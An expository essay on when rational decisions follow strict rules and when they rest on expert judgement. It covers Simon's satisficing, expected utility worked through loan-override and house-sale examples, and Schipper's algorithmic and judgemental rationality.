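# Algorithmic and Judgemental Rationality: Rules, Expert Judgement and When to Override

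## What counts as a rule, a judgement and a rational decision

Some decisions follow from rules. A tax clerk calculates what someone owes by applying fixed instructions to the figures on a form, and any other clerk who applies them correctly will get the same sum. Other decisions rest on a competent person's view of the case. A doctor facing unusual symptoms has training, experience and some general aims, but often no rule that determines the diagnosis. Philosophers, economists and students of organisations disagree about whether the doctor's way of deciding can be as rational as the clerk's, or is only a substitute until someone writes a better rule.

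The dispute in economics goes back at least to 1955, when Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with an agent who has only the information and computing power of a real organism (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bounded Rationality*). Philosophers came to the dispute through the theory of knowledge, by asking how anyone justifies the rules. Institutions tend to mix rules with expert judgement. For example, a bank may score loan applications with a statistical model and also employ loan officers who can sometimes override the score.

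The question of when a person should depart from a rule is easily confused with the question of what makes the departure rational rather than arbitrary. If a nurse skips a step in a drug protocol on a whim, and this happens to spare a patient an allergic reaction, the departure was well timed but arbitrary. A pilot may have sound reasons to ignore a checklist in a particular case and still do better to follow it, if pilots who allow themselves such exceptions make more mistakes overall than pilots who do not.

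### Rules, algorithms and maxims

A rule is a general instruction to conclude or do something whenever stated conditions hold. "Nobody under 18 may join the programme" is a rule, and applying it requires only a date of birth.

An algorithm is stricter, because it is a set of exact steps that guarantees completion of a task in a finite number of steps. The philosopher Harold Brown, in *Judgment and Reason* (1994), gives as examples the ordinary operations of arithmetic and the truth-table method in logic, which tests an argument by checking every combination of true and false for its simple sentences. With *n* such sentences the table has 2ⁿ rows, so the method always ends, but twenty sentences need more than a million rows. Brown points out that a person may sensibly look for a proof instead when the table is too long.

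Some methods consist of rules but carry no such guarantee. Brown's example is the tree method for arguments that contain "all" and "some". The logician splits the argument into branches and has shown it valid if every branch ends in a contradiction. On some arguments, though, the branches keep growing, and the logician must eventually choose whether to continue or look for a counterexample. A rule of thumb guarantees even less, though people can state and follow it and it often works. Examples are asking at a petrol station when lost in a strange town and trying a trigonometric substitution when an integral is hard to solve.

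An algorithm is guaranteed only to complete its specified task. A credit-scoring program will return a probability of default for every complete application, but that probability may be inaccurate, and the bank may have chosen the wrong thing to predict.

A maxim is a general criterion, such as fairness or simplicity, that guides a decision without fixing it. In *Excess of Rationality?* (2009), a paper on the philosophy of management, Frits Schipper lists justice, loyalty, honesty, elegance and "the right person in the right place" as maxims, and says they only "co-determine" the result. A hiring panel that accepts the last of these still has to work out which candidate is the right person, and two panels may reach different answers, each with good reasons. Schipper distinguishes algorithmic rationality, which is deciding by strict and consistent rules, from judgemental rationality, which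 is deciding by maxims that someone must interpret and weigh.

### Judgement, discretion and override

Judgement, on Brown's account, is the ability to assess a case and reach a reasonable decision without following rules. A physician exercises it when she looks over a puzzling set of results and picks out the one worth repeating. Brown requires that the person have expertise in the field and know the details of the particular problem. Someone who knows nothing about bridges and dislikes a bridge design has an opinion, but in Brown's usage has not made even a poor judgement. Brown accepts that judgement is fallible and compares it to physical skills such as catching a ball. Even the best fielder drops some catches, but nobody concludes that the skill doesn't exist or that a beginner would do as well.

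"Judgement" can mean either an ability or the decision reached. "She has good judgement" praises an ability, while "her judgement was that the southern route would be quicker" reports a decision. Brown mostly means the ability. Siegel, in *Rationality And Judgment* (2002), a critique of Brown's account, insists that a theory of rationality has to assess the decisions too. He also objects to building the word "reasonable" into the definition, since people do judge badly and such a definition leaves no name for those failures. Siegel is right about ordinary usage, whatever one makes of his wider argument, so calling a decision a judgement is no evidence in its favour.

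Discretion is the authority to decide, within limits, where no rule fixes the answer. A branch manager has discretion over small loans if she may approve them on her own signature. A new recruit may have plenty of discretion but little judgement, while a veteran with plenty of judgement has little discretion when working from a compulsory checklist.

American credit law also separates formulas from judgement, but it classes some formulas as judgemental. Under the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003), a credit scoring system evaluates applicants "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. To qualify as statistically sound, the system must be derived from data on creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, validated by accepted statistical methods and revalidated periodically. The regulation classes any system that doesn't meet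 these conditions as a "judgmental system". A fixed points table that a manager made up without data or validation therefore counts as judgemental, although a clerk could apply it without any judgement in Brown's sense.

An automated decision system is software that turns data about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision, such as a program that ranks job applicants for interview. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines it as technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the directive covers a system that shows an officer a score, even if the officer makes the final decision. It doesn't cover software that only enforces a clear legal age limit of 18. But it may cover a system whose criteria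 came from people drawing on their own experience and discretion, however mechanically the software applies them. The guide therefore treats writing rules as work that can involve a good deal of judgement.

An override is a person's decision to depart from what a rule or model prescribes in a particular case. According to *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023), by the compliance firm Asurity, the lending industry calls an override "low-side" when the lender treats an application more favourably than the algorithm would. For example, the lender might approve a loan that the scoring system rejects. In a high-side override, the lender treats the application less favourably, for example by turning down an applicant whom the system accepts.

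### Rational decisions and expected utility

"Rational" has a loose sense and a strict one. Schipper uses the loose sense, in which being rational means accounting intelligently for what one thinks and does, both in one's own deliberation and to other people. The account can come before or after the act, but it must be sincere, which rules out reasons invented afterwards to cover a decision. The strict sense belongs to what Brown calls the classical model, in which a belief or decision is rational only if it follows from the evidence by appropriate rules. Siegel gives the example of someone who accepts that Amsterdam is in the Netherlands and that the Netherlands is in Europe, then uses a rule about places inside other places to conclude that Amsterdam is in Europe. A person who breaks a rule can be rational in the loose sense if she has a good account to give, but on the classical model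 she can be rational only if a further rule supports the break.

In either sense, a rational decision can turn out to be wrong. Ancient astronomers who rejected Aristarchus' proposal that the earth moves round the sun were wrong, but Brown holds that they were rational given the evidence they had. The same applies to any decision under risk, since a sensible bet can lose.

For such decisions there is a precise standard. Expected utility theory ranks acts by a weighted average of the value of their possible outcomes:

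$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is an act open to the person, and *s* is a state of the world, meaning something outside the person's control that affects how the act turns out. *p(s)* is the probability of that state, and *u(a,s)* is a number for how good the outcome is if the person does *a* and the state is *s*. The sign Σ means that probability times utility is added up over all the states. In this form, the formula assumes that the states cover every possibility without overlapping, and that choosing the act does not change their probabilities. According to the theory, the person should choose the act with the highest total.

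The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* works through a walker's decision about whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, an outcome the walker values at 5. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Suppose instead that the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order but values carrying the umbrella at 4, going without it on a dry day at 8, and going without it in the rain at 2. Taking it then scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The calculation therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order.

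Utility need not be proportional to money either. The same entry cites Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 or nothing. Its average payout is 10,000 ducats. Buying it can be reasonable for a rich man but not for a pauper, because losing 9,000 ducats would hurt the pauper much more. Simon objected that people seldom have the probabilities, utilities or time that the formula requires.

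### A loan application

Suppose that a bank earns 1,000 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 9,000 if the borrower defaults. Refusing the application earns and costs nothing. The bank is large enough to treat sums of this size as utilities without Bernoulli's correction. If *p* is the probability that the applicant would default, the expected value of lending is

$$(1-p)\times 1{,}000 - p\times 9{,}000 = 1{,}000 - 10{,}000p$$

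This comes to zero when *p* is 10%. Each percentage point above that adds 100 to the expected loss, and each point below it adds 100 to the expected profit. The bank's rule is therefore to lend only if the estimated probability of default is below 10%. Its model estimates one applicant's probability of default at 14%.

| | Would repay (86%) | Would default (14%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
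| Lend | +1,000 | −9,000 | −400 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule prescribes refusal, but the loan officer knows that the applicant's income was low because of parental leave, which has just ended. The model lacks this information. Real mortgage applicants face the same problem. *Pregnancy & Parental Leave*, advice from the Fair Housing Center, a Michigan organisation, describes applicants' income during parental leave as unnaturally low. If the officer approves the loan, the decision will be a low-side override.

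Nobody has yet established how far the officer's information about the leave should move the probability of default. If the true figure, with the leave taken into account, is 8%, lending gains 200 on average; if it is 12%, lending still loses 200. To bring the probability from 14% to below the break-even point of 10%, a recently ended leave would have to be nearly one and a half times as common in applicants who go on to repay as in those who default, among those the model puts at 14%. The officer probably has no statistics on that and must estimate it from experience.

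US law limits what a lender may include in the estimate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* lets a lender consider the amount of an applicant's income and whether it will probably continue, but bars the lender from assuming that people in some category are likely to have children and lose income as a result. So the officer can ask whether this applicant's salary has resumed, but cannot mark the applicant down on the assumption that parents of young children tend to take leave again.

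It is also unclear whether the case calls for judgement or only for a better rule. American mortgage lending already has such a rule. Fannie Mae, which sets standards for many US home loans, treats parental leave as temporary leave from work in *Temporary Leave Income* (2026). According to the mortgage insurer Enact's *Navigating Loan Scenarios with Borrowers on Temporary Leave*, the lender may then use the borrower's pre-leave income if the borrower returns to the same employer by the date of the first payment. A bank with a similar rule could correct the income figure and run the model again, and the officer would have nothing to override. But the writers of such a rule must anticipate each circumstance, and the next applicant's income may be low for a reason they did not list.

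Some applicants whom the officer did not ask may also have had a recent leave, or an equally good explanation, and been refused at 14%. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second Review Process* reports a concern that subjective overrides undermine a credit score's objectivity, and warns that the way lenders use them could amount to unlawful discrimination. An officer who lends here needs some reason to think that she is doing so because of the leave, and that she would do the same for a stranger she liked less.

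One repaid loan would be very weak evidence that the officer had judged well, because even if the 14% estimate is exactly right, 86 of every 100 such applicants repay.

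## Simon's case against calculating expected utility

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also did early work on artificial intelligence, argued that people almost never face a decision as simple as the walker's choice about an umbrella, with two options, two kinds of weather and a known chance of rain. He argued this in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) and returned to it in a set of Stanford lectures, *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). In the lectures he ranks expected utility theory among the great intellectual achievements of the early twentieth century, but says that nobody has ever applied it literally to the real world, or ever could, however large the computer.

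### The four demands

To choose by expected utility, a person needs a full set of alternatives, a utility and a probability for every outcome, and the ability to compute which alternative has the highest expected utility.

Expected utility theory takes the alternatives as given, including those that will become available only later. Simon objects that people spend much of their effort finding alternatives or improving the ones they already know. He informally gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised either a very large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability they couldn't compute. Simon reports that they were extremely reluctant to choose from the given options and tried to invent others that depended less on the event. The theory can be used to compare these new options but doesn't explain how to find them.

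Assigning a utility to every outcome requires a single scale for everything the person cares about. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige may have no common unit for the four, and so may be unable to rank every pair of outcomes, which the completeness axiom requires them to do. Tastes also change with experience. In Simon's example, nobody knows how much they like cheese until they have eaten some. In the 1983 lectures he adds that what people value depends on what they are thinking about. Someone shopping for a car thinks about road trips and not dinner parties. Dieters keep tempting food out of sight, which Simon argues would be pointless if one consistent utility function governed all their choices.

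Calculating expected utility requires probabilities, so it assumes that a person can list the possible outcomes exactly, with no room for surprises, and say how likely each one is. Simon's car buyer has a rough idea of her income and how much she drives, and perhaps suspects she may soon take a job in another city, but she doesn't assign probabilities to the futures that each car would bring.

Even people who have the probabilities often fail to use them. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon describes experiments in which subjects guess the next symbol in a random sequence that is 70% X and 30% 0. Anyone who always guesses X will be right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. Subjects look for a pattern and guess X about 70% of the time, so they are right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of guesses. The calculation is trivial and subjects would have gained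 by following it, so the experiment is evidence that people depart from expected utility theory, but not that they are right to do so. To argue against the theory as a guide, Simon needs decisions for which nobody can do the calculation.

### How the combinations multiply

Suppose a firm must accept or reject each of twenty projects, and the value of each project depends on which of the others go ahead. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations. A computer that evaluates a billion combinations a second will evaluate them all in about a millisecond, but each further project doubles the work.

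| Yes-or-no choices | Combinations | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more projects in the same time. These figures also leave out uncertainty, which would give every programme several possible outcomes, each with its own probability.

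It is sometimes possible to find the best combination without trying them all. If the projects don't affect one another, the firm can decide each separately and needs only twenty comparisons. Simon thinks much of life is like this. Millions of things could in principle influence one another, but at any moment only a few matter much, so people can deal with hunger now and the cold later. He has some doubts about whether this still describes the modern world. Mathematical structure can also help. For example, linear programming can find the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient, even though the possible mixtures of foods are endless.

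Chess is harder, because almost every move changes the value of the others. Simon estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player, or roughly 32 legal moves per turn. He then tried to analyse two middle-game positions as a player might, picking a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checking the opponent's possible replies, and dropping the move if one of them spoiled it. This way he examined fewer than 100 lines in each position. Two positions analysed by Simon himself are only an illustration, but later research on chess players was consistent with his result. According to his 1976 paper, experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

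### Selling a house

The chess player in this example looks for a good move and doesn't try to prove that it is the best. Simon calls this satisficing, and he explains it most fully with the example of a man selling his house.

The seller begins with an aspiration level, the lowest price he would regard as satisfactory, which Simon puts at $15,000. He then searches by waiting for offers. He must accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next, and he stops at the first one that reaches his level, or takes the highest if several reach it on the same day. He sets the level quite high at the start and moves it down or up in response to offers until he accepts one. Simon expects aspirations in general to rise when people find satisfactory options easily and to fall when they don't. A more persistent person may instead keep the same level and widen the search.

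Simon counts $16,000 and $25,000 both simply as satisfactory, though any seller would prefer the larger sum. He defends this by pointing out that the seller may never have both offers at once. The seller has to choose between $16,000 today and whatever tomorrow brings. In an appendix, Simon derives the optimal rule for that choice, which is to accept an offer only if it is worth more than the seller could expect from refusing it and setting the best possible prices from then on.

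To see what the rule requires, suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day he must take whatever he is offered, which averages $15,000. He should therefore refuse $12,000 on the second day, which makes his expected price from that day on (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3 = $16,000. So on the first day he should accept only $18,000, and his expected price for the whole sale is (16,000 + 16,000 + 18,000) ÷ 3 = $16,667. A satisficer who accepts $15,000 or more on the first two days and anything on the third can expect $16,333, which is $333, or 2%, less.

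To earn the extra 2%, however, the seller needs to know the probability of every offer on every remaining day. Few sellers know that, and one who guesses wrongly may do worse than the satisficer. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when people know the probabilities (risk) but can be highly effective when they don't (uncertainty). A seller can still satisfice badly. If he sets his level at $15,000 in a town where similar houses fetch $25,000, he will sell on the first day and miss better offers.

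### Substantive and procedural rationality

By 1976 Simon had two terms for the difference between the two sellers. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the person's goals in the circumstances, whatever thinking produced it. Given food prices and the nutrients required, the cheapest adequate diet is the substantively rational choice, even for a shopper who chooses it by luck. Behaviour is procedurally rational, Simon writes, "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". A shopper who compares prices sensibly but misses the cheapest diet by a few pence is still procedurally rational.

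Simon argued that for many problems only the procedural standard is useful. A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through twenty cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from. Simon saw no point in prescribing the shortest one unless somebody can find it with an acceptable amount of effort. A theory of rationality for such problems should therefore describe efficient ways of finding good solutions.

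His own work in management had taught him to treat optimisation the same way. He and three colleagues devised a method for setting a factory's production, stocks and workforce by expected utility. To make the sums manageable, they assumed that costs followed a quadratic formula (one whose highest terms are squares), which meant that managers needed only a forecast of average sales rather than a full set of probabilities. Simon thought the method useful. But he says in the 1983 lectures that the quality of its decisions depended more on how well the assumptions and data matched the factory than on the maximising, and that a different procedure that maximised nothing might have done better.

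If rationality depends on good deliberation, a rational procedure can lead to a choice that looks irrational. The philosopher David Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality. His *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who satisfices when choosing a hotel for a conference. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and continental breakfast. She rejects an excellent room at $100 with a first-rate rewards programme because it is six miles away, and later books a barely satisfactory one for almost $150. Under her method, $149 and $1 are equally good, rewards programmes don't count, and a low price can't make up for an extra mile. She would probably change her mind if she saw the two rooms side by side.

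The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921 and held that where deliberation takes more time and effort than it is worth, the rational thing is to be irrational. Thorstad reads Simon as avoiding the paradox by judging the act by the procedure that led to it, so that if satisficing was a rational way to choose, booking the dull room was rational. Thorstad thinks people should assess the procedure and the act separately, a view he calls level separation. That seems right about the hotel, because she could have been sensible to limit her search and still have booked the worse room.

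### Ideal standards and the cost of thinking

A defender of expected utility may concede all this about travellers and sellers and say that the theory describes an ideal that people should approach as closely as they can. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, philosophers who take this line compare the ideal agent to the frictionless surfaces of elementary physics. Nobody can check 140 independent beliefs for consistency, because they allow 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², combinations of true and false, but someone who catches more of her own contradictions may still be the better reasoner. But physicists go on to add the friction and get a better model, whereas philosophers often treat their ideal as final. People also do not always decide better as they come closer to the full calculation. Thorstad cites research in which simple decision rules reliably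 do better than complex ones in some settings.

The ideal of maximizing expected utility may therefore still describe the best choice, even if it is poor advice on how to choose. Simon's point about computing does not refute that description. His point about utilities is more damaging, because if a person has no single scale for salary, climate and prestige, there is no highest total against which to judge her choice.

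Another reply keeps optimisation but takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose to explain human thinking as the best use of limited time and mental capacity. They build on bounded optimality, an idea from artificial intelligence. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program it could run would do better. On this approach, a quick and fallible shortcut can be optimal for a creature with a slow brain and little time.

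The loan officer's case shows how the cost of thinking enters the sum. Refusing the applicant is worth 0 to the bank, and lending at a 14% chance of default is worth −400. Imagine that a call to the applicant's employer costs 50 in staff time and has a 20% chance of bringing the estimate down to 5%, at which lending is worth 500. If the news is bad, the officer refuses, as she would have done anyway. The expected gain from calling is

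$$0.2 \times 500 - 50 = 50$$

so she should make the call. If the chance of good news is only 5%, the same sum gives −25, and she should refuse without calling.

Simon knew of this reply and was not persuaded by it. In 1955 he wrote that people do not generally know how much time and effort further search would take. In 1976 he added that even with a formal calculation of when to stop computing, someone still has to devise a practicable procedure for making reasonable choices. The officer has the same difficulty with the 20%. She could improve that figure by looking up how earlier calls turned out, but this takes time, and she would have to decide whether it was worth it.

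### Deciding how to decide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the 1960s by the statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory. He imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any such allowance would lead to paradox, but couldn't show it.

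Thorstad sets out the trouble as a regress. A worker has to decide how much to save for retirement this year. Because working that out takes effort, he also has to decide which method of working it out to use. Choosing a method takes effort as well, so he needs a way of choosing methods, and then a way of choosing that. Each step improves the description of his problem for the same reason as the step before, and nothing in the reasoning tells him where to stop. (A similar regress threatens anyone who tries to justify every rule by a further rule.)

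Some theorists have tried to stop the regress mathematically by showing that, under certain assumptions, the series of ever larger problems converges to a limit that has a best option, or that deliberation beyond some level always leads to the same act. Thorstad replies that such models depart from the worker's real situation, because each level takes much more effort to solve than the last and further levels soon add very little.

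The regress is a bigger problem for resource-rational analysis as advice than as a standard. A program can be the best one for its hardware without having calculated that it is, because evolution, training or a programmer may have produced it. Lieder and Griffiths point out that the standard is attainable by definition, since it compares only programs that the machine can run. But the best program may be one that nobody can find. Someone deciding how long to think about a pension must at some point stop without having calculated that she should. She might follow a fixed rule, such as spending one evening on it, rely on habit, or use judgement in Brown's sense. The regress shows that calculation can't settle everything, but it doesn't show that judgement is better than a fixed rule.

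### A program can satisfice too

The seller in Simon's house-sale example can decide by rules alone, so Simon's denial that rational people calculate expected utility does not by itself support expert judgement. The seller sets an acceptance price of $20,000, takes the first offer that reaches it, and lowers it by 2% after every week without a sale. A programmer could write this procedure in a few lines, and two sellers who ran the program on the same offers would sell on the same day at the same price. The program might run for ever if the offers stopped, so Simon assumes a final date and a price at which the owner can certainly sell. The procedure is then certain to end, which makes it an algorithm in the strict sense.

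In 1976 Simon described a human thinker as an information-processing system with much the same basic operations as a computer, and he explained even intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns. His critique of expected utility is a reason to replace an unworkable calculation with a workable one. Whether a competent person can decide rationally with no rule at all needs a separate argument.

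Setting up the procedure leaves more room for judgement. Someone has to pick the $20,000 and the 2%, and the hotel guest had to decide that breakfast mattered and rewards programmes didn't. But a formula could supply some of these settings too, for instance by using the average price of recent sales in the same street.

### What cheap computing has changed by 2026

Some of Simon's remarks about computers are now out of date. In 1976 he wrote that every strong club player was far better at chess than any program, and that no present or prospective computer could find the shortest route in sizeable travelling-salesman problems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By 2006 a team of mathematicians had found a route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter, using methods that rule out vast numbers of routes at once. Of the four demands, the demand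 for computation has therefore eased the most, although the doubling with each added choice still makes it impractical to check every possibility. Chess programs don't trace every line to the end of the game, except when few pieces remain. They win by finding good moves, much as Simon's theory would suggest.

Probabilities have become easier to get wherever there are records of many similar cases. A bank can estimate the chance of default for millions of applicants almost at once. But more computing power wouldn't have corrected the 14% estimate for the applicant back from parental leave, because the bank had never recorded the leave.

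Computers also help people find alternatives. A chess program lists every legal move, and the rules of chess guarantee that the list is complete. A language model can suggest options for a problem that nobody has put into mathematical form, but without that guarantee. If a family asks one for ten ways to care for an elderly parent, the best arrangement may not be among them.

Cheap computing has helped least with utilities, especially with choosing what to aim at. Simon compares reason to a mercenary because it can help people reach any goal, good or bad, but can't determine which ultimate goals they should have. He accepts that people can still criticise most goals, since most are means to something else. For example, living within one's income is usually wise, but a student may do well to borrow to finish a degree. A computer can help trace these connections between goals. It can also estimate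 someone's utilities from her past choices, but she may not want to be guided by them.

The bank's cutoff of 10% came from a gain of 1,000 on a good loan and a loss of 9,000 on a bad one. If its directors valued the harm a default does to the borrower at 5,000 and counted it as the bank's own loss, the expected value of lending would become 1,000 − 15,000*p*, and the cutoff would fall to about 6.7%. The new arithmetic is easy, but the directors would still have to agree on whether to count the harm and on the figure of 5,000.

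## Schipper's two models: algorithmic and judgemental rationality

Once the bank's directors have agreed on what a default costs, any clerk can work out the cutoff. Agreeing on the cost is a different sort of task, and two sensible boards could reach different figures. Schipper considers both tasks rational. He calls the clerk's way of deciding algorithmic and the directors' way judgemental, and describes each as an ideal type, a pure form that real decisions match only to some degree. He had already introduced the pair, with a third type called reflective rationality, in *Creativity and Rationality* (2001), a reply to management writers who advised managers to become creative by putting reason aside.

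### Deciding by strict rules

Schipper's examples of algorithmic rationality include formal logic, promotion rules, judicial procedures and the decision trees officials use to decide whether somebody has to pay tax. The rules must be consistent as well as strict. Suppose a firm promotes everyone with five years' service and never promotes anyone with a warning on file. The rules conflict for an employee with both, and a clerk who picks one is no longer just applying the rules.

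If the rules are strict and consistent, the same input always gives the same output, no matter who applies them. This allows tight control, since a supervisor can check any decision a clerk makes by redoing it. The rule-based bureaucracy is the typical organisation of this kind. Some philosophers have taken the model as an ideal for all thought and dreamed of a universal calculus.

The drawback is that rules usually take in only a few variables, so a case can be special only by having unusual values for them. The bank's model can register that an applicant's income is low, but it has no field for parental leave. (Schipper's term is looser than "algorithm" in the strict sense. A judicial procedure may drag on without any guarantee of ending, and he says only that the rules "mostly" determine the outcome.)

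### Deciding by maxims

Schipper draws on Brown and on Geoffrey Vickers' *The Art of Judgment* for his model of judgemental rationality, which depends on maxims. Someone has to interpret and weigh these maxims, so Schipper calls the decisions personal, but he denies that they are subjective.

Schipper gives the example of a scientist who is choosing between two theories that fit the data equally well and prefers one because its beauty strikes her. He thinks this is not unreasonable, because elegance is one of the maxims by which scientists judge theories and her feeling is a response to it. Such feelings have no place in algorithmic rationality but can count in judgement, where they are also open to examination. Most feelings presuppose something about the world, as fear presupposes danger, and one can ask whether the presupposition is true, whether the feeling is out of proportion and whether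 stress produced it. An interviewer who feels uneasy about a job candidate, for example, should work out why. If he was vague about why he left his last job, her colleagues can look into it. If she was reacting to his accent, her unease is unreasonable by the panel's own maxim of fairness.

Two people can apply the same maxims and differ with good reasons, so one possible test for telling the models apart is whether disagreement means someone has made a mistake. It does when two clerks apply the same rules to the same figures and get different sums, but perhaps not when two scientists prefer different theories. Schipper does not say how far competent people can differ before one of them must be wrong.

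Someone using judgement can also consider new kinds of information, whereas a strict procedure has to be rewritten first. Financial auditors used to examine a company's figures directly, often by random checks because full checks cost too much. Later they turned to the company's control systems, the arrangements meant to keep its figures accurate. Schipper points out that their maxims, such as independence and objectivity, stayed the same while they began to look for a different kind of evidence. The loan officer does something similar when she considers the applicant's leave.

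### A tax bill, a prison sentence and a job

Most real decisions mix the two models. Suppose a country taxes the whole income of anyone who spends at least 183 days there in a year or has a main home there. The first branch of this decision tree is algorithmic because an inspector only has to count days. The second can require judgement. A woman might rent a flat in the country for work, spend 170 days there, and keep a house abroad where her husband and children live. Her main home could be the place where she sleeps most often or the place where her family lives, and two careful inspectors could disagree. The legislature could remove the doubt by defining a main home as the dwelling where a person spends the most nights. The whole tree would then be algorithmic, but three extra nights at the flat could make it her main home even though her family lives abroad.

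A sentencing guideline might set 24 months for a burglary, add 6 if somebody was at home, and let the judge go up to 4 months either way for the harm done and the burglar's remorse. For an occupied house, the range is 26 to 34 months. Every judge who applies the guideline correctly will get that range, so a sentence of 40 months is a mistake. Within the range, one judge may give 28 months and another 32 for the same crime, both with good reasons. But a judge who gives 34 months because he is annoyed at missing lunch has decided badly, even though the guideline allows that sentence.

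A hiring panel can look more algorithmic than it is. Suppose a hospital panel scores two pharmacists from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria and weights the scores.

| | Knowledge (50%) | Work with patients (30%) | Reliability (20%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.8 |

Candidate A wins. With equal weights, B would have won by 4.0 to 3.7. Anyone who starts from these scores and weights will get the same winner, so the calculation is algorithmic. But the panel started from the two candidates, and another panel might have given A a 3 for work with patients or given knowledge less weight. Whether the procedure counts as algorithmic therefore depends on whether its input is taken to be the scores and weights or the candidates themselves.

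These cases bear on whether Schipper has found two kinds of rationality or two ends of a scale. He says that in actual situations the forms of rationality can all be present to different degrees. This is true of whole procedures. If the legislature cuts the judge's leeway from four months to one, sentencing becomes more algorithmic, though the judge still has to weigh remorse. Single steps look more like two kinds, because when two competent people reach different answers, this either proves that one of them made a mistake or doesn't. But a step can move from one kind to the other. If a court rules that a main home is where the family lives, an inspector who counts nights slept there will then be making an error, although the wording of the tax law hasn't changed.

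### Sound by its own standard, unreasonable from outside

A decision that follows the rules, or the maxims, has what Schipper calls internal rationality. It may still look useless or even irrational from a wider point of view, and he gives one example for each model.

Schipper's example of algorithmic rationality is the ranking of schools by performance indicators. The ranking may follow its rules perfectly, but it may be worthless if there are serious doubts about whether the indicators measure what they should. Suppose the indicator is the share of exam entrants who pass. A school with 100 pupils enters them all, and 80 pass. The next year's group is equally able, but the head enters only the strongest 85. Again 80 pass, so the pass rate rises from 80% to 94%. The school climbs the table although no more pupils have passed, and whoever compiled the table applied the rules correctly. In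 *Rethinking Efficiency* (1998), Schipper argues that anyone who judges a school's efficiency should keep in mind what teaching is for. He follows the philosopher John Dewey in holding that exclusive attention to measurement and standardisation can only improve the methods that schools already use.

The judgemental example is the maxim of loyalty to the organisation, which Schipper says people often use to decide in favour of punishing whistleblowers. If an engineer tells a regulator that her company has faked safety tests, her managers may weigh the case carefully, sincerely conclude that she was disloyal, and dismiss her. Loyalty to an employer may be the wrong maxim when the public is in danger. Or the maxim may be suitable but the managers may have read it too narrowly, since the engineer may have served the company's purpose better than the people who faked the tests.

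The fault in the ranking is easier to expose than the fault in the managers' judgement, because anyone with the data can add the pupils who never sat the exam and see which schools drop. Nobody can rerun the managers' deliberations, so a critic has to argue with them about what loyalty means. But the managers can treat the next whistleblower better without waiting for a rule change.

Neither model protects people against power. Schipper notes that those in charge can impose maxims as well as rules, sometimes so subtly that the people who apply them don't notice. A manager who sincerely believes that loyalty means silence may have learned this from superiors who benefit from that silence.

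### Means, relations and reflection

The two models concern how people decide. Schipper also distinguishes two modes of rationality, which concern what people decide about, and cites a 1996 article of his for this distinction.

Means-end rationality is the search for good means to a given end. The end must be clear enough to guide the choice, and the person needs to know what causes what, including possible side effects. A buyer who wants the cheapest reliable supplier reasons this way, whether she uses a formula or her experience of the trade.

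Relational rationality starts from a relationship, such as that between friends, teacher and pupil, or auditor and client, and the values it involves. It can help people decide which ends are worth pursuing, but they have to interpret the values and may get them wrong. Schipper gives the example of the fashion for treating patients as customers. It was meant to make doctors less paternalistic, and he allows that this was perhaps right, but he questions whether the two relationships are the same. A doctor who prescribed whatever patients asked for, as a shop can reasonably do with its goods, would soon harm someone.

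Reflective rationality means examining the rules, maxims, ends and values one has been using. Schipper divides it into four kinds, which the school ranking can illustrate. Empirical reflection is looking at what people actually do and value, which might reveal that heads are keeping weak pupils out of exams. Wondering reflection is looking for what everyone has overlooked, such as music or whether the children are happy. Critical reflection is asking whether it is acceptable to leave these things out. Systematising reflection is organising the results better, perhaps into a new set of indicators. People needn't go through all four, so a parent who already cares about music can criticise the ranking at once.

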